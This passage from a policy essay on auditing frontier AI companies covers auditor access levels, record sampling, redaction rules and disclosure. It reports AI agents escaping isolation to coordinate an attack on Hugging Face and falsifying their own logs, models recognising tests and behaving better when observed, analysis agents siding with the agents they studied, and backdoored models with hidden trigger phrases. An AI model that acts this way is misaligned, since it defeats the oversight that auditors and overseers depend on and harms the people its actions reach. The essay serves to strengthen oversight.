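An auditor with black-box access can test a model only through its outputs. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that an informative audit needs at least this much access. It gives the auditor direct evidence about the system, and the auditor can easily repeat tests and doesn't need a theory of how the model works internally. It also carries fewer risks for the company than deeper access. Cen and Alur leave open when an auditor needs more.

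Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that a rigorous audit requires more than sending prompts to a system and seeing its outputs. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of possible prompts. A model with a backdoor, for example, behaves normally until it sees a secret phrase. If the phrase is any three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities, and an auditor who tried a million a second would need almost four years to try them all. Black-box testing also doesn't show why something went wrong. When a system refuses a request, the auditor may be unable to tell whether the model is safe or a separate filter blocked the request.

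With white-box access, which includes weights and activations, the auditor can calculate which changes to a prompt would make a forbidden answer more likely, and use this to find such prompts instead of guessing. The auditor can also train the model further to see whether it has a dangerous ability that its refusals hide. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, which covers code, documentation, training data and the company's own test results.

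Most of the evidence that white-box methods find more than black-box methods comes from models whose weights are public. Tools for reading activations are also still immature, so an auditor with complete access might not understand what it sees. But an auditor with only black-box access would still have no way of finding the backdoor. A contract should therefore treat access to outputs as the minimum and tie any further access to a particular question.

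### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) turns this debate into a set of options. Casper co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent endorsement of his argument. The paper separates access to the model, information about the model, and time, then combines them into three access levels (ALs). These differ from the AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues, which also cover how much confidence a conclusion deserves.

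| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts to several versions, including one without safety training; written reasoning; filters on or off | Topics in the training data, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), how well the filters work, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 working days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
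| AL2 | As above, plus training on the auditor's own data, the probabilities behind each word and the filters' responses | As above, plus detailed settings and internal test methods | At least 20 working days | Models with a large jump in ability |
| AL3 | As above, plus full activations, freer retraining and direct access to the filters | As above, plus the contents of the training data, full internal test reports and staff access rules | More than 20 working days | Cases where the release decision depends on the results |

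Charnock and colleagues read AL1 as the minimum under the EU code, though they accept that others may read the code differently. The access evaluators actually get has often fallen short of it. For example, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, an evaluator can run tests it already has, but it can rarely design new ones or repeat those that failed. Extra documents also help little, because the evaluator has no time to read them.

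They think AL2 is clearly achievable, because it is unlikely to create serious security risks and existing safeguards can probably handle any that remain. AL3 is more experimental. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

The levels suit tests of what a model can do, which is what Charnock and colleagues designed them for. They do not include staff interviews or records of who decided to release a model and why, so a company could grant full AL3 access and still keep an auditor from learning whether it followed its own safety framework. An audit of the whole company would also need those interviews and records.

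### What more access buys

Arguments about access usually assume that more is better. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much additional access helps. For each of three audit tasks, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to act as the auditor. They varied how far into the model the probe could see, how many queries or transcripts it had, and how large it was, as a measure of computing power. They ran every combination 64 times.

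| Task | Models under audit | Access, from least to most | Data | Probe size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Prediction, raw score, three inner layers | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect a developer's substituted answers | 1,500 small classifiers | Prediction, raw score, three inner layers | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 500 to 100,000 |
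| Detect a language model's lies | Four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Reply text, word probabilities, six inner layers | 100 to 3,000 transcripts | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

In the *fairness* task, the probe estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. Larger probes cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was large enough to use them. Access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, so an auditor mainly needs more outputs to estimate it better.

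The *substitution* task imitated a dishonest developer. The auditor asked about one case, and the developer sometimes returned the model's real answer to a similar case with the opposite result. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by the chance that it would rate a random false answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A probe given only the final prediction scored about 0.5 however much data or computing power it had. Access to the model's raw score added 0.08 on average, the inner layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added another 0.05. More queries helped up to about 100 per model.

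For *lie detection*, the researchers used transcripts of a language model whose system prompt told it either to answer truthfully or to deceive. Access to one inner layer raised the probe's score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no inner layers, 0.92 with one inner layer and only 100 transcripts, and 0.98 with one inner layer and 3,000 transcripts.

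These results can help auditors negotiate access. If a company refuses to show a model's internals, an auditor measuring fairness could accept more queries instead and lose little. An auditor checking whether the company is returning the model's real answers should not accept this substitute, because predictions alone would not help, however many the auditor collected.

The figures themselves may not carry over to frontier models. The classifiers in the first two tasks took five numbers as input and had 56 neurons in their inner layers. Each probe was trained on more than 1,000 similar models for which the researchers knew the right answer, whereas a real auditor may have only one model and no known answer to train on. In a network that small, the layer nearest the input may also contain information that is much harder to find in a model with billions of parameters.

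The lie detectors worked on full-sized language models, but Goyal and colleagues found that they did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. Their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When a model under pressure picked a different answer from the one it normally gives, the detectors for two of the models did no better than guessing. More transcripts often made these results slightly worse, and deeper access did too for some kinds of lies, perhaps because the probes had learned the quirks of one sort of lie. An auditor who reports that a lie detector found nothing should therefore say which kinds of lies it was trained to detect.

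The study also left out the company's records, so it provides no evidence about the value of logs, documents or interviews. These matter more than activations for judging how the company behaved.

### How many records to read

An auditor usually can't read every record, so the size and choice of the sample matter a great deal. Suppose 1 release or access record in every 1,000 shows a violation, and the auditor draws records at random. The chance of seeing at least one violation in *n* records is:

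1 − 0.999ⁿ

For a 95% chance, *n* must be 2,995. Dividing 3 by the violation rate gives a quick approximation of 3,000. Smaller samples do much worse than people tend to expect.

| Records drawn at random | Chance of seeing a violation |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
| 300 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 2,995 | 95% |
| 4,603 | 99% |

This assumes that the auditor recognises every violation it reads. If it misses half of them, it needs about 5,990 records for the same 95% chance. Finding no violations in the sample also doesn't prove that there are none in the rest of the records. The auditor would be unlikely to find none in 2,995 records if the rate were 1 in 1,000 or higher, but could easily find none if the rate were lower. In some areas, a single violation could be a disaster. For those, the auditor should search all the records by computer and use the random sample to check how much the search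 missed.

If the company picks the sample, the calculation no longer applies. A company with 100,000 records, 100 of them bad, could hand over the other 99,900, and the auditor would read 99.9% of the records and see nothing wrong. This can happen even if the company is honest. An employee who sends over "the release files" may leave out the records for models that only staff used, and those records may contain all the violations.

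The auditor should therefore draw the sample itself from a complete list. To test whether the list is complete, it can pick items from a different source, such as computing bills or network traffic, and check that each one appears on the list.

### The investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

The best-documented example of these problems is the outside investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate during a test of hacking skills, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits, trying to work out what the agents had done and why.

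The parties agreed on seven questions in advance, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they tried to hide their actions. OpenAI set the dates under review and added the question of whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded how training had produced the behaviour, OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned repairs. The researchers could therefore describe the incident but couldn't say whether OpenAI had done enough to prevent another.

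#### Transcripts that arrived late

OpenAI planned a single two-day visit. The researchers began with about 80 transcripts of agents' work that OpenAI had selected, and received about 200 more after asking for wider data. They received the full set of messages between the agents late on the last day. In early August they sent OpenAI a proposal for more complete records, but said they were willing to go ahead without them if the report explained the gap. OpenAI chose to go ahead without them because collecting everything would have taken much longer.

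On the second visit, the researchers tested how complete their set of transcripts was. They took random messages from the agents' shared board, found 15 about the attack, and looked for the agents that had written them. At first they found only three of those agents in their set. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger scale and estimated that the set covered about 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the researchers back and gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts, selected by a simple search that they could understand. This time they traced 99 of 100 random messages to agents in the set, though a few of these matches were only probable.

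OpenAI had chosen the first transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, not to make itself look good, and the set was full of bad behaviour. But the researchers couldn't use it to tell how common each behaviour was or what they were missing. They learned only from the fuller set that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records. At least 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, all of them apparently small tests. The researchers would have missed this if they had published after the second visit. More generally, an auditor can't fully trust a log that the system under investigation can change.

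#### What the researchers could not see or check

The outside researchers could not question the main model behind the attack. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The outside researchers also could not search OpenAI's systems directly, so they had to request each set of data. But they spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers, whom they describe as forthcoming.

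Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), far more than three people could read in six days. The researchers gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. These agents missed a large amount of data for one draft chart and reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. They also tended to side with the agents they were studying, and in one case did not make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis, but could not rule this out. An auditor who relies on a model like this should at least have a second company's model repeat part of the work.

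OpenAI, the company under investigation, set the limits on redaction. It could redact any information that wasn't already public, except the broad scope and terms of the investigation. It allowed the public report to include 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the private report had more than 100. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

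METR also wrote that it knew a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this influenced its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its substantive claims. METR's account is stronger evidence of this pressure than the second-hand accounts of evaluators who fear losing access, because METR is describing the effect on its own report.

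The investigation was still worth doing, because OpenAI shared far more than it had to and the public learned things the company might not have published itself. But each extra visit and new set of transcripts depended on OpenAI's goodwill. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation, covering causes in training and whether the repairs would work, could take weeks or months. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the terms and wanted access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes. The comparison is useful for lawmakers because an airline cannot decide which questions the board may ask.

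### Evidence prepared for the test

Even complete access can mislead an auditor if the system being audited behaves differently when observed. Volkswagen's diesel cars are the standard example. Their software used signs such as speed, air pressure and steering wheel position to recognise an official emissions test. It ran the pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

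The readings in the official laboratories were accurate, so repeating them would not have exposed the cheating. It came to light because researchers at West Virginia University, who weren't looking for fraud, put portable equipment in cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Volkswagen at first blamed technical faults, then admitted cheating in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its new models. The regulators needed both the independent measurements and the power to keep cars off the market.

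An AI model can produce the same result without anyone planning it. Tests often look artificial, with invented companies, tidy problems and no real consequences, and a model may learn to recognize this. A 2025 paper by Needham and colleagues, cited by Goyal and colleagues, found that language models often detect when they are being evaluated. A model that behaves well because it recognizes signs of a test may behave worse in ordinary use. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose low rate of deception in tests might have been partly due to its awareness of being tested.

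Auditors can compare test results with logs of real use to check whether the model behaves the same way in both. If a model never disables its monitoring in 1,000 tests but does so twice in a week of work for the company's own staff, the tests were probably misleading. Auditors can also make tests more realistic, such as by building them from real tasks. If they have access to the model's activations, they can look for internal signs that it has recognised a test, then see whether its behaviour changes when they suppress those signs. None of these methods is conclusive, since logs may be incomplete and auditors may miss signs that the model has recognised a test.

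People can prepare for an audit too. Managers who know the date can tidy the files and rehearse the interviews. An auditor can make this harder by choosing a past week at random and asking for its records, because the company can't go back and behave differently.

### Trade secrets, privacy and security

Companies have good reasons to resist some requests. The most serious risk is probably that someone steals the model's weights. Charnock and colleagues add that word probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and that an evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. A leaked list of successful attacks on a company's filters would help criminals. Logs also contain users' private conversations, which may mention their health or their employer's secrets, and those users never agreed to an audit.

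The model's weights are the most dangerous evidence to share, but auditors often don't need a copy. To check whether a company kept its promises, an auditor mainly needs documents, logs and interviews. If the auditor needs to study activations, the company can keep the model on its own servers and let the auditor run approved tools there, either on site or through a restricted connection. The auditor then has to check that this is the right model, for instance by comparing digital fingerprints, because the company could otherwise substitute a safer one.

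For sharing documents, Charnock and colleagues suggest methods that other industries already use, such as reading rooms, background checks, accounts that expire automatically and records of every file an auditor opens. The company can also divide the work so that no one person sees everything. Secure enclaves, which are sealed computing environments that let an auditor analyse data without copying it, may eventually allow more access. For now they can be cumbersome, and related privacy tools still work poorly on very large models.

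To protect privacy, the auditor could write a search that runs on the company's servers across all the logs and returns only counts, then read a small random sample with names and other identifying details removed. Removing identities may hide that 40 suspicious requests all came from one person, but replacing each name with a consistent code keeps that pattern visible.

These measures also take up company staff's time, which is a burden during a launch. A single contact person and standard terms would reduce this burden. The employee-level access that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised embedded evaluators would reduce it further, since the evaluators could look up many things themselves.

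Some disputes will remain, so a contract or law should set out what happens when a company refuses a request. The company should have to give its reason in writing within a few days and offer a substitute, such as letting the auditor read a document under supervision instead of keeping a copy. The auditor decides whether the substitute is good enough. If it isn't, the auditor narrows its conclusion and records the refusal in the report. A regulator or an agreed arbitrator could overrule the company when the missing evidence is essential.

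The rules should also require companies to preserve evidence. When a model is under investigation, the company should keep a working copy that investigators can query in a sealed environment until the investigation is over. OpenAI had a sensible reason to lock away a model that had just helped to attack another company, but if investigators can never query such a model, they lose it as evidence.

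## Deciding what must be disclosed, and to whom

An auditor can see everything it needs and still be unable to tell anyone outside the company what it found. Developers have usually kept control over what auditors can disclose. In July 2025 OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that outside testers needed its approval to publish results of tests run before a model's release. They could publish without approval only if they ran the tests independently after the release. OpenAI also made the final decision on which of their findings appeared in its system cards, the documents it publishes alongside new models.

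An audit requirement has to replace such terms with its own. These should specify who gets which version of the report, what the public version must contain, and who decides whether the company can leave something out.

### Separate reports for the board, the regulator and the public

The auditor's report to the board should give the exact fault, the person responsible for it, management's reply, and the time and money a repair would take. Most of the test results can go in an appendix. The auditor should send the report directly to the board, because executives might otherwise soften criticism of their own decisions.

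Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a recent agreement under which the public will get a redacted report and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete findings. Managers therefore can't hide a finding from the people who oversee them. But directors may put the company's interests first, so a full report to the board does not replace one to a regulator.

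A regulator has to check whether the company obeyed the law and how it compares with its rivals. For this it needs the full findings under the same headings for every company, a list of the requests the company refused, and a copy of the public report with the redacted passages restored and highlighted. The law should exempt technical details from public records requests. Otherwise the company has good reason to fight over what goes into the regulator's copy too.

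Everyone else needs less detail, but the public version should include what the problem is, how serious it is, whether the company has fixed it, and how much the auditor was able to check.

If there are several versions of the audit report, the public one may be more favorable than the others. METR found this kind of gap in Anthropic's own risk report of August 2026, and an auditor under pressure could produce one too. The auditor should have to sign a statement that all versions reach the same overall conclusion, and the public version should at least mention every material finding that the others describe in full.

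### What a useful public report contains

A report can cover every required topic and still give readers almost no useful information. The examples below are about a fictional company that promised to monitor all the AI agents its staff use.

| Topic | Uninformative version | Useful version |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "We reviewed the company's AI safety practices." | "We examined how the company monitored its internal AI agents from January to June. We did not examine its products for customers." |
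| Refused access | "The company cooperated throughout." | "We asked to interview 20 people. The company refused six of them, all from the team that trains models." |
| Methods | "We followed best practice." | "We drew 3,000 agent sessions at random from the company's full list and spent 80 hours trying to get past the monitoring." |
| Material findings | "The company could strengthen its monitoring." | "The company promised to monitor every agent. For 11 weeks it did not." |
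| Company's disagreement | "The company has reviewed this report." | "The company believes the unmonitored agents could not have done serious harm. We disagree, because they could change training code." |
| Reasons for redactions | "Some details are confidential." | "The company removed two sentences on how agents avoided monitoring, because they could help attackers. We agree with this." |
| Effect of redactions | Nothing | "Without those sentences, readers cannot judge how hard the fault is to repair." |

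If a company refuses six interviews and the audit report doesn't say so, readers will assume that the auditor spoke to everyone it wanted to. Auditors may be tempted to leave out refused requests because listing them can look like a complaint. Transluce plans to report which access it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions.

If the company disagrees with a finding, its response should appear beside it so readers can compare the two arguments. An investor and corporate adviser writing in the Financial Express, an Indian newspaper, adds that a dispute over wording shouldn't bury a finding.

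Readers should also learn what the company changed during the audit. An earlier version of METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risk listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones, including some new ones. The numbers fell partly because Anthropic had dealt with many of the original points. In one case, Anthropic had first told METR that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide its real reasons. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report.

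That is a good result for the audit, but someone who saw only the finished documents could think Anthropic had been right from the start. In 2026 METR made this easier to follow by publishing both of its reviews of the Claude Opus 4.6 report, with an appendix on how the two differed. It recommended that readers use the review of the original report.

### What happened when water companies had to write to their customers

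Drinking water offers better evidence on disclosure than AI does. A 1974 American law required water suppliers to tell customers when they broke safety standards, but they often didn't. In 1993 a microbe in Milwaukee's water supply made about 400,000 people ill and killed more than 50. Congress responded in 1996 by requiring suppliers to give customers an annual report on contamination, starting in October 1999, according to the Transparency Policy Project.

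*The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) examined whether these reports changed how suppliers behaved. It followed 517 community water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003, almost ten years before the first reports and about four years after. Larger utilities had to mail the report directly to their customers, and the paper estimates that this requirement reduced their total violations by 30% to 44%. The effect on violations that threatened health was somewhat stronger.

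The utilities may have wanted to avoid complaints, bad press or awkward questions from local politicians. They probably weren't afraid of losing customers, because most households can't switch to another water supplier. This is encouraging for AI audits, because most people affected by a frontier company's risks can't take their business elsewhere either.

The study covers only one state, and larger utilities differ from smaller ones in ways that could also affect violations, such as having more money for repairs. Utilities also usually collect their own water samples, so some of the improvement could come from changes in how they tested. *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2023) later used national data from 1990 to 2001 to compare three methods of disclosure. It matched similar water systems and compared how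 their health-based violations changed over time. The reporting requirement again reduced violations, but Baker and colleagues describe some of their other results as less robust. The evidence is therefore stronger for requiring a report at all than for any particular way of delivering it.

The speed of disclosure also matters. According to Mountain Citizen's *When water safety violations arise, quick public notification can help prevent millions*, research published in *The Review of Economics and Statistics* found that households bought noticeably more bottled water after hearing about a problem with their tap water, but only if they heard immediately. An annual report can push a supplier to do better next year, but it comes too late to protect people from water they have already drunk.

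These results can't be applied directly to AI, because a water report can compare each contaminant with a legal limit, whereas much of an AI audit consists of judgements. But AI rules can still copy how water reports are delivered. They could require the company to send a two-page summary to every business that pays for its models, and to link to it from the page that announces each new model. If the rules only require the company to make the report available, the company may put it somewhere few people look. The rules should also set a deadline (Illinois has a 30-day publication rule) and provide a faster route for emergencies. For example, an auditor that finds outsiders can access an unreleased model should tell the board and the regulator that day.

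### METR's pilot with four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, shows how disclosure works when companies take part voluntarily. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a single public report about all four.

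The companies had no right to approve that public report, which METR considers a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. As a courtesy, they received a draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. Because the companies still controlled the confidential evidence behind METR's conclusions, a reader may get a conclusion without the evidence that would show whether it is right.

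METR acknowledges that any company could withdraw from the pilot without public notice, for any reason, until it had approved some non-public information for the report. If a fifth company had joined, read a damning private report and left, the public would have seen the same list of four names. A company with something to hide has the most reason to leave, so silent exits could make the industry look safer than it is. Announcing the participants at the start would solve this, though fewer companies might then agree to take part.

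Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it judged it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it calls a subjective judgement. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without any note. Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report did better, because it marked every redaction where it occurred in the text. Marking each redaction is harder in a report on several companies, since a gap next to a company's name can itself reveal something, but METR could have listed how many redactions each company made and why.

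METR also admits that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its choices. This need was one reason METR offered the silent exit, and it led METR to set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies.

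Dropping a claim you can't defend is good practice whoever the client is. Avoiding comparisons between companies is a bigger loss, especially for lawmakers. METR stands by its conclusions, and nobody has shown they were wrong. But if a respected evaluator that could write its own conclusions still held back, people drafting audit rules can't assume that editorial independence is enough. The rules should make some of these choices for the auditor, for instance by requiring it to list every redaction and answer the same questions about each company, so that it doesn't have to risk goodwill by asking to do so.

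### The argument over publication in October 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI called for "editorial independence" a few days later. In October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish and were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October. One person said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

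The companies feared that evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators, and banning evaluators from working inside two companies at once. The ban would protect secrets, but it would also make each evaluator more dependent on one company and leave the evaluator with no other company to compare it to.

Both companies disputed part of the account. Anthropic said the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published. But Anthropic kept the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while those evaluators learned how its models work. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose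 whether it had made major redactions.

These replies only narrow the disagreement. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators, and OpenAI confirmed that it decides what to redact. A contract seen by Reuters could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If the company also decides what counts as confidential, it would have little need for a right to approve the whole text.

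Anthropic's reason for treating new evaluators differently is also weak. Newcomers will make more mistakes, but a right to comment would be enough to catch them. New evaluators are also the least able to resist unreasonable edits, since they have no reputation or record of access to rely on. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that, days after the first Reuters story, Anthropic announced terms that let METR publish without approval, subject to narrow redactions that METR can challenge in public. Public pressure may have helped, but according to Reuters' source, the talks were already changing before the story appeared.

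### One finding under three redaction rules

The invented company in the table promised to monitor every internal AI agent, but for 11 weeks it failed to monitor 24,000 of 200,000 agent sessions, or 12%. Any session that started in a particular coding tool bypassed the monitoring. A manager learned of this in the third week and put off the repair until after a product launch. The company has now repaired most of the fault, but not all.

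*Company consent.* Under this rule, the auditor can publish confidential information only if the company agrees. The company says the session numbers would reveal how heavily it relies on agents, the name of the tool would help attackers, and the manager's decision is a staff matter. Each reason sounds plausible, but with all three details withheld, the public reads only one sentence: "The auditor identified a gap in monitoring coverage, which the company is addressing." If the auditor refuses to sign, the public learns even less.

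A company with this power might not use it. Anthropic had the right, under a non-disclosure agreement, to review METR's 2025 report before publication, and Anthropic made no changes. METR had an informal understanding that the review was only meant to prevent leaks. But the same terms would allow a less scrupulous company, or the same company in a bad year, to remove much more.

With *narrow categories*, the contract lists the only permitted reasons for a redaction. It might allow the company to remove instructions that would help an attacker, trade secrets about how it builds models, and personal information. The company can remove the names of the tool and the manager, but it has to leave in the broken promise, the 11 weeks and the decision to put the launch first, even if they are embarrassing.

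The company still claims that the session numbers are a trade secret, and it refuses to release even the percentage. The auditor can't print the figure, but it can write: "The company removed the share of sessions affected. We do not think this figure is a trade secret, and without it readers may underestimate the failure." Journalists then know what to ask for. If the true figure were 1%, the company would probably rather publish it than let people imagine something worse, but if it were 12% or 60%, the company might prefer the criticism. Public objections are therefore less likely to lead to disclosure when the hidden information is more damaging.

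Under the third rule, a referee with no stake in the result reads the disputed passage in private and decides what to disclose. The Financial Express piece proposes this for disclosures that could enable harm, with an independent reviewer who has security expertise as the referee. Judges do something similar when they read a confidential document alone before deciding whether the other side may see it. In this case the referee might publish the 12%, withhold the total number of sessions, and keep the name of the tool secret until the auditor confirms that the repair works.

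| Part of the finding | Company consent | Narrow categories | Neutral referee |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company broke its promise for 11 weeks | "A gap in monitoring coverage", with no length | Public | Public |
| It failed to monitor 24,000 of 200,000 sessions | Secret | Secret, but the auditor objects in public | 12% is public, the totals are secret |
| A manager delayed the repair because of a launch | Secret | Public, without the name | Public, without the name |
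| Sessions from one coding tool bypassed monitoring | Secret | Secret | Public, without the tool's name until the repair works |

A referee gives the public the most information here, but only because the referee is competent and independent. If the company chooses and pays the referee, the rule works like company consent, only more slowly. A referee who fears being blamed for a leak might also withhold too much. Unlike the other two rules, this one has no record in frontier AI from which to judge how often these problems arise.

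The best arrangement is probably a short list of permitted categories of redaction, with a referee to settle disputes over material findings. The parties should name the referee before the audit starts, and a regulator or a common levy should fund the role. The referee could adapt the four tests that Anthropic asked METR to apply to its redactions in 2025: how much the company had removed, whether METR agreed with the stated reasons, whether the redactions fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether anything removed was material to METR's disagreements with the company.

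METR accepted all of those redactions but suggested that Anthropic summarise one important group, which concerned how much more capable Claude Opus 4 might be than earlier models. The final version described the kind of evidence Anthropic had shared with METR but left out the figures. A referee could order such a summary whenever the company has a good reason to withhold the details.

A disputed passage must not hold up the rest of the report, which the auditor should publish on the original date, marking what is missing. The referee could have ten working days to decide, after which the passage becomes public unless the company has shown that publishing it would help someone cause serious harm. Publication should be the default because the company would otherwise gain from every delay.

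If no law applies and the company won't accept a referee, the auditor should insist on narrow categories of information the company may withhold and on the right to object in public. It should refuse any ban on publishing about whole subjects. Transluce, for example, can't publish results about OpenAI's internal-only models, so even a serious finding about one would go only to the company and its board committee.

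### Would publication do more harm than good?

Companies have a fair concern that disclosure could reveal trade secrets. METR agreed in 2025 that the details Anthropic removed from its sabotage report would plausibly help competitors. But a company can keep a training method secret and still disclose that it broke a promise. A rival would learn little of use, for example, from the fact that 12% of agent sessions went unmonitored.

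The greater risk may come from information the auditor holds but never publishes. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models through METR's account and used a substantial amount of its credit. In May, someone probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data, according to METR (2026). The consequences were limited, but METR treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. It also sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted within METR, as described in a separate post (METR, 2026). Redacting the public report does not prevent the theft of unpublished information, so a company worried about theft should ask the auditor for better security instead.

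A public description of how to get past a safeguard helps attackers until the safeguard is fixed. Security researchers have long told the software maker first and published the details later, often after about 90 days. The same method would work for the coding tool in the example, because the company can repair it.

Some weaknesses in AI models can't be fully fixed, and people may find a new way around a filter soon after the company blocks the old one. A fixed disclosure deadline could therefore force the auditor to publish an attack that still works. For weaknesses like these, the public report should describe the type and severity but never the method. In rare cases, criminals could learn where to look even from that description, for example if a filter against biological weapons had stopped working completely. The auditor could then delay publishing the whole finding for a few weeks,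 provided that it tells the regulator immediately and the regulator sets the publication date.

*Lawsuits.* Lawyers may advise a company to resist any report that a plaintiff could quote. But keeping a report private doesn't necessarily keep it out of court, because American courts can order a company to hand over relevant documents. Companies also face lawsuits without any audit. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face. A public investigation of that attack already existed, and its findings may have helped the state's case, but the attack would have led to legal action anyway.

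The fear of lawsuits could still do damage if it led companies to choose mild auditors or put less in writing. Lawmakers could reduce that fear without granting full immunity, which would go too far because lawsuits are one of the few ways people outside a company can act on what they read. For instance, US federal courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later repair to prove negligence, and an audit law could make clear that this rule covers repairs made after an audit.

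Staff may be less candid with an auditor who will publish what they say. An engineer, for example, may not want to admit a mistake. The auditor can reduce this worry by leaving out names, combining what several people said, and looking for documents that prove the same point. It's difficult to know how well this works because people who stay silent leave no record.

Staff probably have more to fear from their employer than from the public. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that, under the terms Apollo Research described for its pilot at OpenAI, assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but isn't on a pre-approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good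 Evaluators*, Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm it.

Asking the company to confirm a claim is a sensible way to keep rumours out of a report, but it also tells the company what someone said, and in a small team the managers may guess who it was. thezvi adds that OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were fair, other employees could take them as a warning.

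The company's wish for candid staff is a reason to keep a finding's sources secret, even from the company, but not a reason to keep the finding secret. In 2025 Anthropic let METR contact volunteers and other employees privately, although METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. An audit rule should give every employee the right to speak to the auditor alone, forbid the company from trying to identify who did, and let the auditor confirm a claim from records without revealing who first made it.

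## Making companies act on the findings

A company can publish in full an audit report that finds serious faults, and then do nothing about them. The fictional company in the previous section failed to monitor 12% of its AI agents' sessions because one coding tool bypassed its monitoring. If it replies only that it "takes the finding seriously and will strengthen its controls", it hasn't committed to doing anything specific by a set date, and next year's auditor may find the same fault.

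### From a finding to a repair

A more useful reply would be a repair plan that an outsider could check:

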